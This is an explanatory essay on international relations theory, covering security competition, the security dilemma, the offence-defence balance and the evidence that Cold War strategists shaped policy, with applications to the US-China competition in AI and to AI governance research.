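# International relations theory on security competition and arms control, and its use in governing advanced AI

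## Why states without a common authority compete for security

International relations theory is the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another. A large part of it concerns security competition, in which states try to protect themselves by building up their own military power or holding down that of others. Another part concerns arms control, which is cooperation between possible enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Much of this work dates from the Cold War, when scholars were trying to understand nuclear weapons and the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments and researchers now use its terms to discuss the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI).

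### Anarchy and the reason to arm

States have no government above them. If one state breaks a treaty or invades another, the victim has no police to call and no court that can enforce a judgment. Scholars call this condition anarchy, though they do not mean chaos. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, tells students that it means only the lack of a "night watchman or ultimate arbiter" above states, according to an account of his teaching from CNAS (2012), a Washington think tank. The opposite is hierarchy, which is how domestic politics is organised. States under anarchy can still trade, sign treaties and remain at peace for decades. The United Nations does not end anarchy, because member states supply whatever force the organisation has and five of them can veto its use.

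Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, are each content with what they have. (Writers in this field attribute wants and fears to states as shorthand for the people who govern them.) B has an army, and an army that can defend a border can usually also attack across it. A's leaders think B is peaceful, but they cannot be sure, and they can be even less sure about whoever will govern B in twenty years. Trusting B would save them the cost of an army, but if they were wrong, they might lose their country, and nobody would give it back. Even if the odds were twenty to one that B would stay peaceful, many governments would pay for the army. B's leaders then reason the same way about A's new army, so each state's precautions alarm the other. Scholars call this problem the security dilemma.

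In the interview *Conversations in International Relations*, Mearsheimer (2006) argues that great powers would have to compete, and might fight, even if all of them were satisfied with the status quo. He calls this situation tragic because nobody in it is an aggressor. If leaders misjudge a rival's intentions, they have no higher authority to turn to, which he compares to dialing 911 and getting no answer.

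The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Mearsheimer draws from it. It shows why a state that wants only to survive would seek some protection, but not how much.

### Waltz's structural argument

Realist scholars treat states as the main actors in world politics and competition among them as its normal condition. Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics among Nations* (1948) was the standard textbook for a generation, traced this competition to a human lust for power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* points out that no observation or experiment could establish this explanation.

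Kenneth Waltz explained security competition without appealing to human nature. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he used microeconomics as his model. A firm in a competitive market has to keep its costs down, whether its owner is greedy or generous, because firms that don't will go out of business. Waltz argued that states are in a similar position. They want to survive, and no one else will ensure that they do, so they learn to protect themselves. This pressure comes from the way states are arranged, which Waltz called the structure of the system. His approach is called structural realism, or neorealism.

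Waltz defined a structure by its ordering principle, whether its units do different jobs, and the distribution of capabilities, or how power is spread among the units. Among states, the ordering principle is anarchy. Inside a country, courts judge and armies fight, but every state has to provide its own defence and its own law. Since anarchy persists and states keep doing the same jobs, only the distribution of power changes from one period to the next. Waltz therefore used it to explain how a world of two great powers differs from a world of five. His definition leaves out ideology and form of government, which is how he could explain why regimes with little else in common arm, form alliances and watch their rivals in much the same way.

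The scheme also led him to expect little cooperation, because each state is unsure what the other intends and worries that the other will gain more. A state may refuse a trade agreement that would make it 5 percent richer if the same agreement would make its rival 10 percent richer, because the rival could spend the difference on weapons.

Waltz assumed that states live in anarchy and want to survive. He did not assume that their leaders act rationally, and he did not try to explain particular decisions. He left cases where a state behaves foolishly to a separate theory of foreign policy. Mearsheimer calls this an "escape hatch", and the criticism has some merit, because if every departure from Waltz's theory belongs to some other theory, it is hard to say what event would count against his.

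### How much power is enough

Realists who accept that anarchy makes states arm still disagree about when they stop. Defensive realists, who follow Waltz, hold that states seek enough power to be safe and then mostly try to keep what they have. Beyond that point more power is a liability, because the other great powers will combine against a state that grows too strong. Barry Posen, one of Waltz's students, sets out the hopeful side of this view in *The Best Defense*, a review of Mearsheimer's main book in The National Interest. He writes that where geography, technology or social organisation favours the defender, all states can in principle be safe at once, even under anarchy.

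The book was *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), and it made Mearsheimer the leading offensive realist. Offensive realists hold that states seek as much power as they can get. He builds the argument on five assumptions:

- The system is anarchic.
- All great powers have some capacity to attack.
- No state can be certain of another's intentions.
- States want to survive.
- Great powers calculate rationally.

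From these he concludes that a state's "ultimate goal is to be the hegemon in the system", meaning the only great power in its region. He reasons that no leader can work out how much power is "appropriate", and that what is enough today may not be enough later, so the safest course is to remove possible rivals while there is a chance.

Mearsheimer qualifies this argument, as Glenn Snyder notes in *Mearsheimer's World* (Snyder 2002), a long review of the book. In Mearsheimer's account, great powers expand only when an opportunity comes up and the benefits clearly exceed the costs, and they wait when others block them. He also considers global domination virtually impossible, except for a state that could devastate its rivals "without fear of retaliation."

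Snyder was puzzled that Waltz and Mearsheimer reached such different conclusions from such similar premises, and he restated their dispute in economic terms. He treated security as the probability that nobody will challenge a state's core interests over some span of years. Each addition to a state's power raises that probability slightly, and a sensible government stops adding power when the burden of the next addition outweighs the benefit. For Waltz the returns diminish, so states stop well short of hegemony. Mearsheimer implies the reverse, that a state already ahead can gain more power with less difficulty, so it keeps going. On Snyder's reading, they differ because Mearsheimer assumes, without saying so, that great powers value security very highly. This assumption is about states rather than the international system, which is awkward for two theorists who wanted to explain state behavior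 by the system. Slenzok's *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer’s Offensive Realism?* similarly concludes that Mearsheimer's assumptions, as written, do not produce a world in which states relentlessly seek hegemony.

The objection looks sound. Uncertainty about a rival is a reason to be strong, but trying to dominate is dangerous too, because it gives every other power a reason to join forces. Whether it is safer than restraint depends on how quickly the others react and whether the weapons available at the time favour attack, and the five assumptions don't settle either question.

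History has not settled the dispute. Mearsheimer's best cases are Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany, which all tried to dominate their regions when Waltz would have advised against it. All three were defeated, much as Waltz would have predicted. Mearsheimer has to show that their leaders calculated sensibly with what they knew, and he admits that otherwise "my theory would fall apart". The only modern success he recognises is the United States in the Western Hemisphere, and he concedes that the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 does not fit his theory. He has also said he would accept that he was wrong if American troops left Europe and little had changed there ten years later. His position has not softened since. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (Mearsheimer, 2026) applies the argument to 226 years of great-power competition, and a summary of the same title in India's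 World quotes him as writing that "States in anarchy have no choice but to compete".

### How to read a game table

Arguments like this one depend on what each side wants most and what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions, offers a compact way to write this down. In the table below, two states each choose whether to arm or hold back.

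| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | Both save money; neither gains an edge | B gains an edge over A |
| **A arms** | A gains an edge over B | Both pay; neither gains an edge |

A chooses the row and B chooses the column, usually without knowing the other's choice. The two choices together determine the outcome, so neither state can pick a cell alone. A reader can work out what A would do by comparing the upper and lower cells in each column, and what B would do by comparing the left and right cells in each row. Most published tables put two numbers in each cell instead of words. The first number is for the row player and the second is for the column player, and a higher number means an outcome that player prefers. An entry of "1, 4" in the upper right cell would mean that A does badly there and B does well. Often only the order of the numbers matters, in which case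 a 4 is better than a 3 by an unspecified amount.

The prisoner's dilemma is one of two games that often appear in writing on arms. In it, the police hold two suspects in separate rooms and invite each to testify against the other. A suspect does best by testifying while the other stays silent, and worst by staying silent while the other testifies. Both do better if neither testifies than if both do. Similarly, each government would most like to arm while its rival does not.

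The stag hunt comes from a story in Rousseau. A party of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a hare, but a hunter who stays after the others have left goes hungry. Governments in this position prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, including a one-sided advantage, but each fears being the only one to hold back.

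In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, a state does worst when it holds back and its rival arms. In the prisoner's dilemma it does best by arming while its rival holds back, and in the stag hunt it does best when both hold back. Mearsheimer's great powers, which take an advantage whenever they can get one without losing too much, are close to a prisoner's dilemma. Two states that want only to be safe are closer to a stag hunt. An outside observer may see the same missiles in either case, and so may not be able to tell which game the states are in.

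### Three questions

The literature on security competition and arms control addresses three questions that are easily confused: why states arm, what keeps armed states from fighting, and when they can agree on limits. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union armed against each other for about forty years, avoided open war with each other, and signed treaties that limited some weapons while they kept building others. Explaining why they armed does not by itself explain why they avoided open war or signed the treaties.

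Different people also studied these questions. Walt (1991), in *The Renaissance of Security Studies*, describes how the strategists of 1955 to 1965 concentrated on deterrence, which means preventing an attack by making it look likely to fail or to bring too much harm on the attacker. They took Soviet hostility for granted and asked how to make threats of retaliation believable. Warnings that each side's hostility might increase the other's came mainly from academics in peace research. Anyone who applies deterrence theory to a new rivalry therefore also adopts its assumption that the other side is an aggressor. Waltz and Mearsheimer start from the premise that nobody can be sure whether it is.

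For readers who come to the subject from AI, Zwetsloot's *Syllabus* (2018) sorts the literature by concept, including bargaining, verification and the balance between offence and defence. Zwetsloot notes that almost none of the readings on those concepts mention AI. Applying the concepts to AI means arguing by analogy, and each analogy needs checking.

### The United States and China in late 2026

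The United States leads China in AI by some months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months, and at 13 to 14 if Chinese laboratories could not closely follow American work. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives a similar lag and puts US AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, against 47 for the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that the lag could grow to nine months. The size of the gap depends heavily on how it is measured. The Chinese entrepreneur Qi (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), notes that the same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world before the firm revised its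 tests in October and twelfth afterwards, while the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap that month at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Volz and Metz (2026), in *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, report that both governments see AI as decisive for military, technological and economic advantage. The Los Angeles Times reported in May that Anthropic's Mythos model, which officials and industry regard as an unprecedented cyberweapon, had alarmed both capitals. Many in Washington think the first to build AI that matches people at any intellectual task will leave everyone else behind. Beijing puts more weight on spreading AI through its economy and tends to suspect a trap in American proposals for limits. When the researcher Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United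 States would need before it could slow down, nobody had a clear answer. Waltz's theory implies that some lead short of domination is enough, though Mearsheimer's implies that no leading state can know how large that lead must be.

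## Which works are thought to have shaped security policy, and how strong the evidence is

A few books and articles are reputed to have changed how governments dealt with rivals and nuclear weapons, but such claims are hard to check. Many people credit an article by the diplomat George Kennan, published in Foreign Affairs in July 1947 and signed "X", with founding containment, the American policy of keeping Soviet power within its existing limits. Lynn-Jones questions this story in *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*, because Kennan was a serving official rather than a scholar persuading the government from outside, and because American policy already reflected much of the article when it came out. This was partly because Kennan had made a similar analysis in a long telegram to Washington in February 1946, which officials read widely.

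A historian needs three kinds of evidence to show that a work shaped policy: that officials knew the work, that they acted in line with it, and that they would have acted differently without it. The third kind is the hardest to find, and there is too little of it to show that the "X" article shaped policy.

The table rates eleven works by this standard. Most of the writers were civilians at American universities or at RAND, a research institute that grew out of an Air Force project after the Second World War. The ratings are judgements, and no work gets the top rating, which would require records showing that officials changed policy because of it.

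| Work | What people credit it with | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bernard Brodie (editor), *The Absolute Weapon* (1946) | The view that nuclear forces exist to prevent war | Weak. American planners went on preparing to win a nuclear war for years |
| George Kennan, "The Sources of Soviet Conduct" (1947) | Containment | Weak for the article, better for the telegram of 1946 |
| Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (1954) | Keeping American bombers out of reach of a surprise attack | Fairly strong, though the Air Force was already moving that way |
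| Albert Wohlstetter, "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1958–59) | Building nuclear forces that could survive a first strike | Moderate. Work on missile submarines had begun before it appeared |
| Thomas Schelling, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) | Treating limited war as bargaining; the 1963 hotline | Moderate. Schelling advised officials, and later ones often name him |
| Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) | American-Soviet treaties limiting nuclear arms and missile defences | Moderate to fairly strong. Both governments also had other reasons to sign |
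| Thomas Schelling, *Arms and Influence* (1966) | The gradual bombing of North Vietnam | Weak for the book, which came out after the bombing began; moderate for the ideas |
| Robert Jervis, "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) | Interest in arms control that favours defensive weapons | Weak for any one decision. Its influence is mainly on research and teaching |
| Kenneth Waltz, *Theory of International Politics* (1979) | A habit of explaining rivals by the balance of power | Weak for any one decision, though many officials say it influenced them |
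| Michael Doyle, "Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs" (1983) | President Clinton's policy of spreading democracy | Moderate. Clinton used the finding to argue for a policy he already had |
| James Fearon, "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) | No particular policy | None for governments; strong for academic research |

### What officials said when asked

*2011 Policymaker Survey* (Avey and Desch, 2013) asked former officials about their use of scholarship. Avey and Desch tried to reach 915 people who had held senior national security posts under George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton or George W. Bush, and 234, about a quarter, completed the survey. They give much of the credit for that response to Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser who signed the invitation. The average respondent was 59 and had spent 24 years in government, and 26 percent had a doctorate.

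The officials said whether they knew each of six theories and, if they did, whether it influenced their work for the government. The last column below combines the two answers, because a theory that few officials know can still have influenced a large share of them.

| Theory | Knew of it | Of those, said it influenced their work | Rough share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured destruction | 99% | 56% | 54% |
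| Population-centric counterinsurgency | 70% | 65% | 45% |
| Waltz's realism | 69% | 54% | 36% |
| Clash of civilizations | 90% | 32% | 27% |
| Democratic peace | 56% | 47% | 26% |
| Expected utility | 21% | 45% | 9% |

Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which two states can each destroy the other even after being struck first, and the theory holds that this makes them less likely to fight. The survey covered the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's form of expected utility theory, which treats leaders as weighing gains and losses and acting on the result. The 45 percent figure for expected utility theory represents about 20 people.

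Among officials who knew of mutual assured destruction, 59 percent said they had read about it in scholarly works such as those of Brodie, Schelling or Jervis. The question grouped the three scholars together, so we can't tell how many officials had read each one. Among those who knew Waltz's theory, 47 percent said they had read *Theory of International Politics*, which would be about a third of everyone asked. That seems high for such an abstract book, and some officials may have overstated their reading.

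Avey and Desch also asked the officials to name research that had been useful. Six answers mention Schelling, one of which calls his work on deterrence "fundamental", and none mentions Fearon. Opinions of Waltz were divided. One official considered his earlier book, *Man, the State and War*, probably the most useful framework, while another found his 1979 book as abstract as it had seemed in college. A third dismissed most debates about offence, defence and realism as "sterile". Only 4 percent rated formal (mathematical) models as very useful, compared with 54 percent for historical case studies, which suggests that officials are unlikely to pick up bargaining theory from journals. LSE's *What do policymakers want* (2014) quotes Avey and Desch as saying that the gap between what scholars aspire to and what policymakers need is widest at the top of government and tends to grow with the policymaker's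 education.

These answers can't show that a theory changed a decision. An official who says that mutual assured destruction influenced the work may mean only that the Soviet Union could destroy the United States, which would have limited what anyone in Washington could do even if Brodie and Schelling had written nothing. People are also poor judges of where their ideas come from, and those who like scholarship were probably more willing to answer a scholar's questionnaire. Everyone in the sample served after 1988, so their experience in those posts can't show what shaped the decisions of the 1950s and 1960s that people usually credit to the strategists. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* adds that the respondents were mostly senior people from the Defense Department, whereas scholarship often enters government through junior staff.

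Two later surveys came from the Teaching, Research and International Policy project (TRIP) at the College of William & Mary, which had helped with the first. TRIP (2018) collected 625 responses from officials in security, trade and development. Again 99 percent knew of mutual assured destruction, but only 55 percent knew of the "nuclear taboo", the argument that a moral norm restrains leaders from using nuclear weapons. Most said social science gave them an intellectual background, and 24 percent said it applied directly to parts of their work. The most common serious obstacle was lack of time.

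This survey also contained an experiment, which is better evidence of cause than recollection. Each official was told what share of experts believed a policy would benefit the United States, and the share varied at random. When it was 52 percent, 27 percent of officials said this made them more likely to support the policy. When it was 93 percent, 77 percent of officials did. The policy was hypothetical and officials had nothing to lose by agreeing, but the result suggests that they listen when scholars agree. Security scholars rarely agree that much, as the dispute between Waltz and Mearsheimer shows.

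Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues (2023) contacted 3,579 people who had served under George W. Bush, Obama or Trump for the *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report*, and 291 (8 percent) responded. About 20 percent of respondents named academic articles or books among their three main sources of information on world affairs, compared with 48 percent for internet news. The questionnaire did not cover particular theories, so it is unknown whether the figures for Waltz or expected utility have changed since 2011.

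### How ideas reach a government

The best case for direct influence is a RAND study of where to base bombers. In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND how to choose overseas bases for them. Wohlstetter, who led the study, thought it was more important to ask how many bombers would survive a Soviet surprise attack. His team compared several arrangements, including stationing bombers near the Soviet Union, keeping them in the United States and using foreign bases only to refuel, and refuelling them in the air. For each arrangement, the team calculated how much damage the surviving bombers could do for a given budget.

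Bases close to the target shortened flights and so appeared to save money, but the Soviet Union could reach them easily, and a modest number of bombs would have destroyed most of the aircraft on the ground. Wohlstetter's team at RAND recommended keeping the bombers at home and using the foreign bases for refuelling, and it briefed Air Force officers dozens of times before the final report came out in 1954. The Air Force accepted the main point, but it had begun buying tanker aircraft before the study was finished, and it ended up relying on aerial refuelling more than the team had advised. RAND seems to have sharpened and sped up a change that the Air Force might have made anyway.

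The advice was easier to act on because the client had asked for it, owned the bombers and could move them. General theories have no such client, so their ideas reach policymakers more slowly.

One of these is for the author to take office. Halperin joined the Pentagon in 1966, five years after publishing the arms control book with Schelling. Lynn-Jones gives the example of Jeane Kirkpatrick, whose 1979 magazine article on dictatorships so impressed Ronald Reagan that he met her, brought her into his campaign and later made her ambassador to the United Nations. Ashton Carter published an early article in International Security, the journal Lynn-Jones edited, and eventually became secretary of defense. In the 2022 survey, 38 percent of officials had also held a position at a university or college. But presidents tend to appoint people who already agree with them, so an article may help its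 author get appointed without changing anyone's views.

Lynn-Jones puts more weight on teaching. He thinks officials read certain articles as students, absorb a view of the world from them and act on it decades later. This is plausible but, as he admits, almost impossible to measure. He knows of no article in his journal that changed American policy by itself, and he finds it telling that none of its authors ever claimed to have written one, since authors generally exaggerate their influence. Articles can more easily get officials' attention. When Mearsheimer attacked the Navy's plans for war with the Soviet Union in the mid-1980s, the chief of naval operations released a declassified version of the strategy in response, and the secretary of the Navy debated him on television.

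Emanuel Adler described another route by which ideas reached policy in "The Emergence of Cooperation", a 1992 article in International Organization. He studied what he called an epistemic community, a network of experts who share a body of knowledge and a view of what policy should follow from it. In the late 1950s American strategists and scientists, many of them around RAND, Harvard and MIT, developed the modern idea of arms control. Some of them then advised or joined the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, which adopted the idea as a basis for negotiation. Soviet experts encountered it at scientific conferences and later in the talks themselves, and in 1972 the two governments wrote it into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted missile defences.

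Adler's account can explain why Soviet leaders, who at first thought it absurd to give up a purely defensive weapon, had agreed to do so by 1972. They also had a simpler motive, the fear of losing a race in missile defence to a richer country with better electronics. The two explanations are compatible, since fear gave Soviet leaders a reason to want a limit and the theory gave both sides a rationale for limiting defences.

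### Schelling and the bombing of North Vietnam

The most serious charge against the strategists is that Schelling's ideas shaped the American bombing of North Vietnam. Schelling had written that a state can use force to bargain, by inflicting some pain and threatening more until the other side changes its behaviour. Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign that the United States began on 2 March 1965, clearly resembled this approach. The United States gradually intensified the bombing and paused it from time to time to see whether North Vietnam's leaders would negotiate. History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War*, an extract from an article by the journalist Fred Kaplan, makes the strongest version of the claim. It says that President Johnson and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara adopted Schelling's concept when they were looking for ways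 to step up military action in early 1964.

John McNaughton, McNamara's closest aide on Vietnam, was the link between the theory and the Pentagon. He and Schelling had become friends in Paris after the Second World War. *Tempered by war* (Basha i Novosejt and McNulty, 2022) draws on McNaughton's diaries and finds that he approached Vietnam with Schelling's ideas rather than the military's. He was at first optimistic that bombing could work as a signal, but grew sceptical when it did not produce results and eventually joined the dissenters inside the administration. *Expertise, Ideas, and Making Foreign Policy* (Gavin, 2020) also traces the influence through McNaughton, but claims only that Schelling's concepts helped to shape the strategy.

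Other people wanted to bomb North Vietnam for reasons that had nothing to do with Schelling. Walt Rostow, who became Johnson's national security adviser, had helped choose bombing targets in Germany during the Second World War and concluded that well-chosen targets could win wars. Basha i Novosejt and McNulty note that he was recommending bombing in Vietnam as early as 1961. Breaking morale was also a familiar aim of bombing long before Schelling wrote about it. According to *The Air Wars in Vietnam* (2025), Johnson hoped that steadily heavier attacks might break the North's morale and end its support for the insurgency.

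The campaign's gradual pace, the feature that most resembles Schelling's ideas, also has a rival explanation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Rolling Thunder* attributes the restrictions on American pilots partly to fear of a confrontation with the Soviet Union and China. A president who wanted to hurt North Vietnam without bringing in China might well have started small and paused often, even if his advisers had never read Schelling.

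The language of signals did reach the cabinet. Cooper recounts in *When Narratives Clash* that Secretary of State Dean Rusk explained a five-day bombing halt in May 1965 by comparing it to a phone call that Hanoi had failed to pick up. But Rusk could have made that comparison without game theory, so it is weak evidence that the theory influenced him.

The full extent of Schelling's own involvement is unclear, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines*, which reports that he later denied any direct influence on American policy. *Arms and Influence* came out a year after the bombing began, although he had developed its ideas earlier. In Kaplan's account, McNaughton asked him in 1964 what the United States should demand that North Vietnam stop doing, and how it could check that Hanoi had stopped. After more than an hour, neither man had a good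 answer. Schelling did advise that the bombing should last no more than three weeks, because if it hadn't worked by then it never would, but it went on until 1968.

It is therefore too strong to say that Schelling's ideas "guided" the campaign against North Vietnam. They gave McNaughton a way to design and defend a gradual campaign, and McNamara listened to him, but this evidence doesn't show that the United States would have left North Vietnam alone without them.

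### The case that theory came second

Some historians think that most claims of influence would weaken on inspection. In *Blind Oracles* (2006), Bruce Kuklick studied American foreign policy thinkers from Kennan to Henry Kissinger and concluded that those who mattered, such as Kissinger, did so because they understood politics and power. Other brilliant thinkers supplied, at best, a rationale for policies that leaders had chosen for political reasons. Kennan's "X" article fits this description, and so does Clinton's use of the democratic peace. In January 1994 Clinton told Congress that democracies don't attack each other, but his administration had already announced its policy of enlarging the community of democracies in 1993.

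Marc Trachtenberg, a historian of Cold War strategy, makes a related criticism. He argues that the strategists treated the danger of nuclear war largely as a matter of weapons and warning times, while the leaders who faced the Berlin crises were arguing about the future of Germany. If he is right, the theory left out much of what the decisions were about.

Francis Gavin's view of the theorists' influence is harder to classify. His book *Nuclear Statecraft* (2012) argues that "flexible response", the Kennedy administration's move away from all-out nuclear retaliation, was largely rhetoric. But in the 2020 essay he credits Schelling and Halperin with laying the groundwork for the ABM Treaty and the agreements limiting strategic arms, and he asks whether the reader would accept a world without Rolling Thunder if it also lacked those treaties. That question makes sense only if Schelling's ideas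 were necessary for both the bombing campaign and the treaties.

The scholars were probably more important for the treaties than for the bombing. A cautious politician can think of bombing gradually without any help, but hardly anyone would think, unprompted, that two enemies should agree to leave their own cities open to attack. The scholars had been recommending this for ten years before a government did it, so they have a fair claim to some of the credit. Kuklick's argument is weakest here, because leaders can only adopt a rationale that somebody has already thought of.

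In the Stimson Center's *What the Last Century of Efforts to Bridge the Beltway/Ivory Tower Gap* (2023), Desch argues that American governments turn to social scientists when a threat is acute, and that scholars drift back towards method and abstraction once it recedes. Nuclear weapons gave civilians an unusual opening because generals had no experience of fighting a nuclear war either. Even then, not every official welcomed academics. In a March 1951 memo, a State Department analyst described their contribution to a conference on aid to poor countries as "drivel". By the early 1970s relations between scholars and government had cooled, and scholars who went to Washington, such as Kissinger and Zbigniew Brzezinski, mostly stayed there.

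This would explain a pattern in the table. Brodie, Wohlstetter and Schelling wrote while the opening lasted, and people can at least name decisions their work might have affected. Jervis, Waltz and Fearon published their best-known work after it had narrowed. Their theories may be better, but the evidence that governments acted on them is weaker.

### How the same works reached AI governance

The later theorists have had more influence on AI research, so far mainly through teaching. Zwetsloot compiled the 2018 syllabus after running a two-week course at Yale that May on arms control and arms races. The syllabus recommends Schelling and Halperin's book as still the best introduction to the strategy of arms control, and assigns its chapters on inspecting and regulating an agreement. Schelling's other two books appear under bargaining and deterrence, and Jervis's 1978 article appears under the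 balance between offence and defence. Zwetsloot chose Fearon and Charles Glaser, another political scientist, over Waltz for a general framework. The syllabus also includes Adler's article, because scientists and companies are likely to have a central role in any mutual restraint on AI.

Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* in August 2018. Its section on international security covers what could drive states into a race to develop AI, and how they might agree to avoid one and check that others were complying. Zwetsloot had listed the agenda as forthcoming and thanked Dafoe, Miles Brundage and Jade Leung for advice. Dafoe later went to Google DeepMind, Brundage to OpenAI, and Leung to OpenAI and then the British government's AI Safety Institute. Zwetsloot helped found an organisation that places technology specialists in the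 US government. Lynn-Jones would look for careers like these, although some of them lead to companies, which had no comparable role in nuclear strategy.

RAND has also returned to the subject, with a programme on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd list instability as one of the five. They warn that states could race for AGI, or even fight over it, because of what they expect it to do, whether or not anyone ever builds it. The worry resembles those of strategists of Wohlstetter's generation. The three surveys of policymakers all predate RAND's programme, so they can't show whether officials act on this worry, and the evidence for this newest influence consists of reading lists, research agendas and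 job moves.

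## How one state's defence becomes another's threat

John Herz, a German-born political scientist, named the security dilemma in the journal *World Politics* in 1950. He thought it would arise among any groups with no authority above them, whether people were peaceful or aggressive by nature. Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian, described much the same idea in *History and Human Relations* (1951), but he was more interested in how a government that knows it means no harm easily forgets that its rival can't be sure of that.

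In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) tried to explain why the security dilemma is severe in some periods and mild in others. A householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars, he observes, but much of what a state does to protect itself also makes it more dangerous to others. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, and a navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was partly right. Germany did build its fleet with Britain in mind, but German trade and colonies were already at the mercy of the British navy,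 which the British often overlooked.

### Whether attack or defence has the advantage

How much one state's arms threaten another depends partly on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether attacking or defending is easier and cheaper with the available technology. Jervis separates this into two questions: how much a state must spend to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, and whether a state, given the forces it already has, does better to strike first or to wait.

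The relative cost of attack and defence mostly affects arms races. Suppose that one dollar of defence offsets three dollars of attack, and that state A spends $9 billion on new forces. State B needs to spend only $3 billion to be as safe as before. If B's new forces could also attack, A might respond, but it would need only $1 billion, and the race would soon die out. If it took $1.50 of defence to offset each dollar of attack, B would need $13.5 billion and A would respond with about $20 billion, so each round would be larger than the last.

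The advantage of striking first matters most in a crisis. Before 1914, European leaders remembered Bismarck's short, decisive wars, and both sides thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation. Their armies therefore rushed to attack, but their navies held back because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns would make an attack on a defended port hopeless. This difference between land and sea in the same crisis is some of Jervis's best evidence that the balance between offence and defence affects how governments behave.

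The leaders were wrong about the land war, where trenches and machine guns gave the defender an enormous advantage. Britain and France then expected the next war to be like the last one, so they felt safe behind their fortifications while Germany looked for a way through. Governments act on what they believe the balance between offence and defence to be, and between 1914 and 1940 the major powers overestimated first offence and then defence.

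### Whether others can tell defence from attack

Jervis's other variable is distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If the difference is clear, a peaceful state can identify itself to other peaceful states by buying only defensive weapons. An aggressor has to buy offensive weapons before it attacks, which warns its neighbours. Governments can also agree to ban weapons that are useful mainly for attack.

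Delegates at the disarmament conferences between the world wars spent much time looking for a line between offensive and defensive weapons. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga thought that a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that even without a precise line, practical people could see that some weapons were clearly one or the other.

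Jervis mostly agrees with Simon, and he suggests mobility as a test. A fort can keep an enemy out but can't occupy the enemy's land, while heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns are especially useful for breaking through. But he also gives awkward cases, such as anti-aircraft missiles. They look defensive because they can only be used when the other side's planes come, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Forts can also help an aggressor. Hitler built them, and in 1936 his foreign minister explained that once France could no longer enter Germany, the countries of central Europe would reconsider their foreign policies. Peaceful states may also want offensive forces, to recover lost territory or to help a distant ally.

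### Four worlds

Jervis combined the two variables to get four possible worlds. The table gives the closest historical case for each.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others can't tell attack from defence** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it | The dilemma is milder, and careful states can all be fairly safe. Most of history, including Europe from about 1660 to 1740 |
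| **Others can tell** | No dilemma, but an aggressor can win. Its neighbours get some warning. German tanks and French forts in the 1930s | Doubly stable. The United States and Japan after the naval agreements of 1922 |

Only the cases in the top row come fairly directly from Jervis. He thinks the usual condition is a strong defence with mixed forces, because armies with mobile guns have nearly always supported fortifications. He quotes the historian John Nef, who found that fortresses in Europe regained much of their strength between about 1660 and 1740.

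When attack has the advantage and offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, states can get warning of aggression. Jervis's only example is imaginary, a world in which navies have become very good at hunting missile submarines. In retrospect, the 1930s come close. Most delegates at the disarmament talks agreed that heavy tanks suited the attacker, and tanks did break through in 1940. But France and Britain still believed that the defence was stronger, so they made poor use of the warning.

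His example of the safest world is also imaginary. He writes that Europe would have been such a world in the 1900s if its leaders had understood their own weapons, but he also says that nobody could have distinguished offensive from defensive weapons there for most of the period between 1871 and 1914. The Pacific is a better example. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Japan could still have taken the Philippines, but neither navy could easily cross the ocean and win in the other's home waters. The arrangement worked only while Japan was content with what it had.

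### Frightened rivals and aggressive ones

The four worlds help a government that knows its rival wants only to be safe. Jervis considered the harder problem of a government that doesn't know this in an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He described two models of how rivals react to threats, each implying a different policy.

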